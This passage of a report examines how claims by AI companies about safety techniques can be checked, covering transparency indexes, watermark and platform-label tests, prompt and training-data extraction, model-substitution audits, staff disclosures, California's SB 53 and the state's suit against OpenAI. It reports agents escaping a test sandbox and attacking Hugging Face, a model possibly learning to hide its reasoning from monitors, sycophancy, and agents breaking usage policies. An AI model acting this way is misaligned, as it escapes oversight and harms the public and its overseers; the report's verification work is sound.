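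The survey added information that the public documents lacked. Z.ai, for example, replied that it logs all inputs and outputs of its models during internal use and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. But a survey reply is still the company's own word, and it can be too vague to test. When asked about safeguards for internal use, Anthropic said it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use.

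### Whether stated commitments predict practice

One of the institute's main findings is that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on a gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and what their companies do commercially and politically. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's reluctance to cooperate on policy. They also criticised OpenAI for opposing a California safety bill and changing its position on one in Illinois.

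This finding is a good reason to distrust a chief executive's reassurances about regulation, but it is much weaker evidence about how companies train their models. A company could lobby against every safety law and still train its models exactly as its system cards describe, and the finding doesn't identify a technique that a company claimed to use but didn't.

The institute has firmer evidence that companies have weakened their promises, because anyone can compare successive versions of a document. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" pause development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" a pause, and the institute found no such commitment in the third. This shows that the company changed what it promised, regardless of what it would have done.

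The institute says in its limitations section that it cannot verify companies' individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also says that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. For example, it did not grade how companies protect model weights, because they rarely publish that information. The assumption that reports are truthful fits poorly with the finding about commitments. If stated commitments are a poor guide to practice, so are many of the documents on which the grades depend.

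Mistral made another objection in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, saying that the index's method penalises open models because businesses that download Mistral's weights decide how to fine-tune the models and which controls to add. This is a fair point about filters and monitoring, which a developer can't run on someone else's computers. But Mistral still decides how to train its models before release, and it could publish a safety framework, as Meta did while releasing open weights. The index also gives open-weight developers some credit, since its grading sheets count the release of weights as a form of access for outside safety researchers.

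Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, helped develop the theory of assistance games. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement. One reviewer rejected interpretability research as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", but a different panel might have been more impressed by it.

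Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it, after showing little interest at first. If he is right, the index may improve safety even though its grades are imperfect. The response rate shows only that companies have become more willing to answer questions.

### Indexes of models and agents

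The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index team's announcement of the results, presents the drop as a real decline.

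Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. If the nine returning companies had kept an average of 58 and the four newcomers had averaged 20, the overall average would still have dropped to 46. To isolate the change in companies' behaviour, the researchers would have to score the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

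Scores can also rise quickly without much change in practice. Between the first edition in October 2023 and the second in May 2024, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. AI21 Labs more likely published information it already had than adopted dozens of new practices in seven months. Wan also reports that companies that prepare their own transparency reports score above average. These companies may be more open in general, or they may simply have written down answers to the questions researchers ask.

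The most relevant finding for checking technique claims is that companies tend to publish results from tests of capabilities and risks but disclose less about their methods and about overlap between training data and test questions. Outsiders often can't reproduce the results. A developer can therefore score well for reporting a safety test even when readers can't tell whether a particular training method produced the result.

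*The AI Agent Index* examines individual AI agents, which makes it better suited to checking claims about techniques, because each agent is a particular product. For the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used public information and wrote to developers to record each system's underlying model, tools, uses, test results and safeguards. Developers provided plenty of information about what their agents could do, but little about safety and risk management. Wang and colleagues found much the same imbalance at the company level.

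*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents in greater depth, with one category for evaluation and safety and another for autonomy and control. Company scores often let a safeguard in one product make the whole company look careful, and the index avoids this by giving each product its own entry. But the entries still record what developers disclosed, and a developer can replace the model inside an agent without changing the product's name.

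### What a study of use would need

None of the 30 indicators in the White House study measures whether a company trained a particular model with a particular technique. A study of use would have to score how much each product uses each technique, for a given model version and date. It would also need separate entries for "does not apply", "no evidence found" and "evidence that the company does not do this", since a zero can currently mean either of the last two.

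The evidence would have to come from training and deployment records, which companies are unlikely to open completely. Researchers could still learn a lot from a random sample. They would first sort the combinations by whether the company publicly says it uses the technique, then check some from each group:

$$P(U)=P(U\mid D)\,P(D)+P(U\mid \text{not }D)\,(1-P(D))$$

U means that the company uses the technique in the product, and D means that it says so publicly. Suppose companies claim to use the technique in 25 of 100 combinations. A disclosure index would be 25%. Researchers inspect the records for 10 of the claimed combinations and find the technique in eight. They also inspect 30 of the other 75 and find it in eight. The estimated rate of use is 0.8 × 0.25 + (8/30) × 0.75 = 40%, well above the disclosed rate, even though a fifth of the claims they checked were false. With so few checks,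 the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

Such a study would also measure how often published claims turn out to be true, which no disclosure index can do. In this example, 80% of them are true, and a reader could use that figure as a starting estimate for similar claims that nobody has checked. The researchers would have to choose the sample themselves, because a company could offer only the cases with the best records.

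## Testing the product from outside

Anyone with an account can test an AI product without the company's permission. These tests can show a lot about what the product does, but usually much less about how the company made it behave that way.

### Why behaviour rarely reveals the method

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. The developer may have trained it on examples of refusals, instructed it in the system prompt to refuse, or put a classifier in front of it to block such requests. The user may see the same refusal in each case. If a trained model and a filtered model would both refuse 95% of such requests, a refusal doesn't help show which of the two methods the developer used.

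Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a general version of this argument. Two accounts of how a model works, A and B, are indistinguishable under a test if

$$P_A(D)=P_B(D)\quad\text{for every possible set of results } D.$$

If models A and B give the same results on every test, no analysis of those results can tell them apart, even if the two would behave very differently elsewhere. This overlap can easily happen, because every test covers a limited number of situations and some models pick up cues that someone is testing them. Santos-Grueiro writes about what a model aims at, but the same reasoning applies to training methods. Tests are still useful for finding failures and measuring how a model behaves in the situations they cover.

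A failed test also doesn't show why the safeguard failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that should stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions, and a user who defeats it by threatening to delete the model. If the company had claimed to use adversarial training, the same failure could mean that it never did the training, trained on different attacks, or released a different version of the model.

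OpenAI's GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update in April 2025, contrary to the company's Model Spec. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *SpecEval* that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. Outsiders could observe the sycophancy, but they had to rely on OpenAI for that explanation.

### Marks that a product leaves behind

Outside tests work much better when a technique leaves a trace that little else would produce, as watermarking does by design. An image generator can record an image's origin in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the picture) or alter the pixels in a pattern that software can detect.

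Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, looked for such marks in 50 popular image generators: 10 services that ran their own models, 30 other apps and websites, and 10 tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They asked each system for at least two images, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and read the documentation and any public code.

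The researchers found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Eight of the ten services with their own models had it, but only two of the ten Hugging Face tools did, though the developers of the underlying models often marked images in their own products. Twelve systems used metadata, which anyone can remove from a file. Nine systems put a visible label on their images, but five of them let users switch it off, so only four of the 50 systems (8%) had a mandatory label.

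Six systems used an invisible watermark that their providers had not disclosed. The researchers could find it because the detector was public, but a study of company documents would have missed it. The 38% is still only partly based on observed use, because the researchers also accepted a statement in a provider's documentation as evidence of marking. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images.

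Failing to find a mark is weaker evidence than finding one. Meta said it used an invisible watermark but had not shared the detector, so an outsider would have found nothing whether or not the watermark was there.

European Union law now requires marking. Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to *Watermarking* (2026). Repeating the 2025 study would therefore help show whether companies obey the law, which the original study could not show.

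Text is harder to mark. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text, using a method based on Google's SynthID-Text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain how this works. At each step, the model draws several candidate words, a secret key helps give each one a score, and candidates with higher scores tend to win. A detector with the same key averages the scores in the finished text:

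$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here n is the number of words and g_i is the score of word i. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability in unwatermarked text, while scores in watermarked text average 0.55. Over 100 words, the average for unwatermarked text typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05, so an average of 0.55 would be weak evidence of a watermark. Over 1,600 words, the typical difference is only about 0.0125, so an average of 0.55 would be very unlikely without a watermark.

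Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's public version on two open-weight models. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of marked prose passages 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and between 56% and 59% of those 400 tokens long. It did little better than chance on code, because code often leaves the model few options for the next token.

These results are about the method and don't show that Anthropic uses it as described. As of September 2026, outsiders had no detector for Claude's watermark, so they couldn't confirm that it was there or find out whether Anthropic switched it off for code. They could check Anthropic's statement that Claude's text contained no hidden characters, and the checks supported it. The public detection service that Anthropic has promised would let people test for the watermark in text they know came from Claude.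 Anthropic also says that the watermark can't identify anyone, but the service wouldn't show whether each customer has a separate key, which would let Anthropic trace a text to its source.

### Labels that platforms promised

Several social media companies have promised to read the marks in AI-generated files and show users a label. This is fairly simple to test, because users should be able to see the label.

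The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a small test. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, signed metadata about its origin. They then posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and users had to open the description to see this.

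TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, so the result counts against them. Meta and Pinterest, however, had promised this only for images, so their failure to label a video did not break that promise.

The news site Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025, using 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. Some of the remaining failures came from incompatible marks. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that Pinterest recognised the Content Credentials in OpenAI's files but not in Google's.

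Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues report the most recent test in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On 21 September 2026 they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded these to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos to YouTube, then checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Test | Material | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
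| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 (61%) |

The tests used different files and platforms, so the table doesn't show a reliable industry trend. Instagram probably improved in 2026. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September it labelled all five files from those companies' tools. But five files is a small sample, and Indicator found that the upload device also affects the result.

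In the September test, TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, even though they contained Content Credentials, which TikTok says it detects. X names no detection method, but it labelled seven of the 17 files, so it evidently uses one.

Intact files from well-known tools are also easier to label than much of what people post. The researchers collected 10,722 posts about subjects such as war, elections and AI, and examined a random 500 by hand. The platform had labeled only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes.

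### Instructions and memorised text

Users can also check a company's published instructions by asking the model to repeat its instructions and comparing the two texts. They can do this with Claude Opus 4.5, for example, because Anthropic published its system prompt. A difference doesn't prove that the company published the wrong text, because models sometimes invent parts of their instructions.

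In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss tried to get Opus 4.5 to reveal its instructions and found a long text about the model's personality and ethics that Anthropic had not published (The Decoder, *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*). Weiss first suspected that the model had made the text up, but it was unusually specific. According to a post quoted by Willison (2025), he regenerated the response ten times and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark. He concluded that the document came from the model's training and not from its system prompt.

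Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document, and Futurism quoted her as saying "we did train Claude on it". Anthropic published the full constitution on 21 January 2026 (Willison 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

Memorised text is unusually good evidence of training because a model is so unlikely to produce a long document by chance. If a model that had never seen a document could guess each next word correctly half the time, its chance of reproducing a particular 100-word passage would be

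$$0.5^{100}\approx 8\times10^{-31}.$$

This argument requires a copy of the real document, which Weiss didn't have. Ten nearly identical answers showed that the model wasn't making up a new text each time, but a model can also repeat the same invented text. Only Anthropic's confirmation established that the document was real.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) contrasts recovered text with a more common test, which looks for signs that a model has seen a text, such as the text being unusually predictable to it. A text can be predictable for other reasons, and outsiders seldom have an otherwise identical model that never saw it to compare with. One solution is to pick one of 1,000 random strings and add it to the data before training. If the model never trained on that string, the chance that it would rank it as the most likely of the 1,000 is 1 in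 1,000. A supplier of safety-training data could use this method to check whether a company trained on its data.

Researchers have also recovered post-training data from models with public weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting a model with the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Developers introduce these markers only in post-training, so a model prompted with them tends to output text from that stage.

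The Claude document is strong evidence that Anthropic trained a released model on a written description of its character. It doesn't show how much the training changed the model's behaviour, or whether Anthropic still used its 2022 Constitutional AI procedure.

### Whether models follow their makers' rules

Ahmed and colleagues took 118 rules from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had GPT-4.1 write test prompts and kept 20 for each rule. They then collected answers from 16 models and asked AI judges whether each answer followed the rule. When each company's model judged its own answers, the share judged to follow the company's rules was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Google's rules came from a 2022 document about a chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to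 Google's models.

AI judges can also apply a rule too literally. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, with a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as failing if they explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life.

OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering all the parts of the Model Spec that concern text. In one, the developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe expected some of the improvement because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained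 the older models. The prompts cover simple everyday situations, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models respond to attacks.

Contradictory rules limit what we can learn from any such score. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between principles, and found thousands of cases where specifications contradicted themselves or allowed different readings. For example, when a question is suspicious but possibly innocent, "assume good intentions" can conflict with "stay within safety bounds", so a judge could fail the model whether it helps or refuses.

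Even a perfect score would only be evidence of how a model behaves, which doesn't establish what technique the company used to train it. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably didn't train Claude on its competitor's rules, and Claude probably did well because the two companies want many of the same things from a chatbot.

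An unusual rule is a better test of whether a company trained its models to follow it. OpenAI's Spec asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. Most models did badly at this, but OpenAI's GPT models did well. This is some evidence that OpenAI trained them to follow the rule, though OpenAI could have written the rule to describe how they already behaved.

Chan recommends that companies also publish "process evidence", such as how a specification influences the training data. That would address the method more directly, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's description.

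Tests against usage policies need even more care, because these policies mainly tell customers what they may do. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a 2026 test in which all 16 models, working as agents, did things their makers' policies prohibit. The rate ranged from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These are safety failures, but they don't show that a company lied about its training.

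### Whether it is still the same model

Outsiders can sometimes test whether a service is running the model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a question of whether two probability distributions match:

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

P_actual is the probability that the service gives answer y, and P_spec is the probability that the advertised model would give it. Models choose their words partly at random, so only a pattern across many answers can settle whether the two probabilities match.

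If the advertised model's weights are public, a tester can run a trusted copy. The tester can then generate 99 answers to a prompt with the copy, get one from the service, and rank all 100 by the probability the copy assigns them. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. If its answers to many prompts cluster near the bottom, the service is probably running something else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops a test of this kind that can even detect a compressed version of the same model.

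A provider can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a dishonest service that substitutes another model with probability ρ, so that its answers follow a mixture:

$$P_{\text{actual}}=(1-\rho)P_M+\rho P_{M'}$$

Suppose a company advertises one model but answers some requests with a substitute whose answers score ten points lower on average. If the substitute handles half the requests, the overall average falls by five points. If it handles only 5% of them, the average falls by half a point, and a tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the change from the average alone.

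An honest provider's model can also give unusual answers. Providers choose their own system prompts and settings for randomness and repetition, often without publishing them, so a test that allows for only one configuration may wrongly indicate a different model.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of closed models such as Claude or GPT, but they can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts later. A clear shift in the answers shows that something has changed, which could be the weights, the system prompt or a filter. If nothing shifts, the earlier results are more likely to still apply, though a change could affect only situations that the prompts don't cover. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) warns that such behavioural fingerprints are sensitive to the randomness in a model's answers, and that a provider can disguise them by paraphrasing its output.

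Test results can go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. Chan recounts that in July 2025 an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. A good test result from June would have been little use to someone using Grok after the change.

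## What staff, regulators and courts bring to light

Staff can see things an outside tester can't, such as who received computing power and what went into a training run. Regulators and courts can sometimes force a company to hand over its records. Both kinds of evidence have been growing quickly, mostly about OpenAI.

### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI far more capable than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got the promised resources, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz, summarising that report, wrote that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly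 refused the team's requests for chips.

People read the promise in two ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and the whole company used 200 units in the first year. On the narrow reading, OpenAI owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year, which would be 2.5% of the computing used in the first year. On the broad reading, it owed the team 20% of everything it used, which would be 40 units in that year.

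daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, later put the team's share of computing power at 1–2%. That is far below the broad promise. It also falls short of the narrow promise in the example, though 1.25% would have been enough if the company had used 400 units that year. OpenAI closed the team in its first year, so it could have kept even the narrow promise only by giving the rest of the promised computing power to others working on the same problem.

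Kahn's sources were unnamed, so readers can't tell what they had seen or whether they had a grievance. Leike, who ran the team, is a better witness on whether it was short of compute. Leike wrote publicly on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but gave no percentage. Only OpenAI's allocation records could establish the percentage.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

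On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

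Korbak reported hearing a more specific reason, which was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

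Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information while doing work they thought the company wanted. Korbak can report first-hand what was said in the conversation about the dismissal, but not what the decision-makers were thinking. OpenAI knows its reasons but has an interest in how they look, and it gave few details.

The dispute is weak evidence about whether OpenAI uses the safety techniques it names, because the reported complaints concern the company's motives and culture, not a method it claimed to use and didn't. It may matter more for future evidence, because the researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's remaining staff is less reassuring.

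### When a company reports its own mistake

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, the scoring software had access to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

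This is strong evidence that the error happened, because Anthropic had the training records and little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. It is much weaker evidence that there were no other errors, since a company can't report errors it hasn't found and may not report all the ones it has. Staff testimony can also miss such errors. An engineer questioned before the discovery could have sworn in good faith, but wrongly, that the scoring software was never given the reasoning.

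### What California's law makes checkable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, roughly defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator knows it exists and can ask for it.

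The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, and whether it complies with its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's mistaken statement about the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 might have qualified for this exception if it had concerned a catastrophic risk. The exception covers only statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can owe a penalty even if it acted in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

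Many technique claims fall outside these rules. OpenAI said it had adversarially trained the Atlas agent against attacks on people using a browser. If that claim had been false, SB 53 probably would not have applied, though ordinary consumer protection law might have. But if a company firmly commits to adversarial training in its framework, skipping it becomes a violation. Specific frameworks are therefore more useful to the public but riskier for the companies that write them, so a cautious lawyer may well prefer a list of options.

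SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report problems. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on other protections.

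The duty to report incidents is narrow. A company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the act didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The reports that the act does require go to the state, not the public. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED that it is still strong but the work isn't finished.

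In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of SB 53. They argue that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The act therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues call this a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

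So far California has limited means of verifying what AI companies say about their safety techniques. SB 53 requires neither routine inspections of training records nor outside audits. To check a particular claim, the attorney general usually needs a reason to investigate, and then the company's cooperation or a court order.

### The first complaint under SB 53

A few weeks after California's AI safety law took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint, which concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging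 safety research, and that OpenAI apparently released the model without them.

OpenAI answered that the framework requires these safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

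If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI broke it whether or not the model was autonomous. On OpenAI's reading, whether it broke the framework depends on the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its internal experts found no long-range autonomy, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A court could interpret the framework from public documents, but it would need OpenAI's test results and internal deliberations to judge the company's finding about autonomy.

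The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and apparently no public finding had followed by early December 2026. The case still shows how SB 53 changed enforcement. Companies write their own frameworks, as they did when these were voluntary promises before 2026, but the attorney general can now take a company to court for departing from its framework.

### New York and the European Union

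New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that accept that chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the risks and safeguards of each model that could pose systemic risks. The public may see only a summary of these documents.

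Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to check these documents. It can demand more information, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger reason to answer accurately than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

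In a letter to California before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to treat companies as compliant with its rules if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork. A signature shows only that a company has made a promise, so Californians would have had to rely on officials elsewhere to find out whether the company kept it.

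### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He had already negotiated with the company over its conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said the state had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". That phrase does not specify a practice that anyone could inspect. The suit concerns more specific assurances about monitoring and secure testing.

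*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public. The table gives the state's description of three of them, and the last column lists records that could help a court decide.

| What OpenAI had assured the public, according to the state | What the state alleges | Records that could help settle it |
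|---|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly and kept constant watch over experimental tests | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the July attack, that agents had left the test environment | Monitoring logs, alerts and staff responses from those weeks |
| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment | Security reviews and staff warnings from before the tests |
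| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and training | Settings for the test models, and the internal rules on changing them |

The two sides may agree on some of these facts. KQED reported that OpenAI itself said it had switched off safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. The two sides would then argue about whether OpenAI's public statements allowed for this. A reader could reasonably take "safeguards throughout development" to cover testing. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure a dangerous ability with the filters on.

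California alleges that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The exact wording will matter here too. "Continuous" is easier to test than "robust", which is a matter of degree, because one unmonitored period would show that the monitoring wasn't continuous. If the framework contains a firm commitment to such monitoring for internal tests, the monitoring logs could show whether OpenAI kept it.

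The state makes all its factual allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. In an earlier suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements, but makes all its other allegations on information and belief.

One allegation has a better source, because California says OpenAI itself admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Companies rarely exaggerate such things to a regulator, so the figure deserves more weight than the state's description of OpenAI's culture. But the public has only the state's account of the admission, and it is unclear what counted as losing control. An agent's brief visit to a forbidden website might count the same as an attack on another company.

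California relies on two legal grounds. The first is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant it to. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public, such as polluting a river. A nuisance claim doesn't need a false statement, so the state could win on this ground without the court deciding whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

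The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted a violation by each defendant for every user who had seen a misleading statement, and there were a million such users, the penalties would come to $5 billion.

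Before suing, the state tried to obtain the records by subpoena. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that Bonta's office opened its investigation in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and that reports of a wider federal inquiry into AI developers appeared at about the same time. According to Headwaters Wire, the state served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the state says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

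OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. Pusateri said the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said that since July, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

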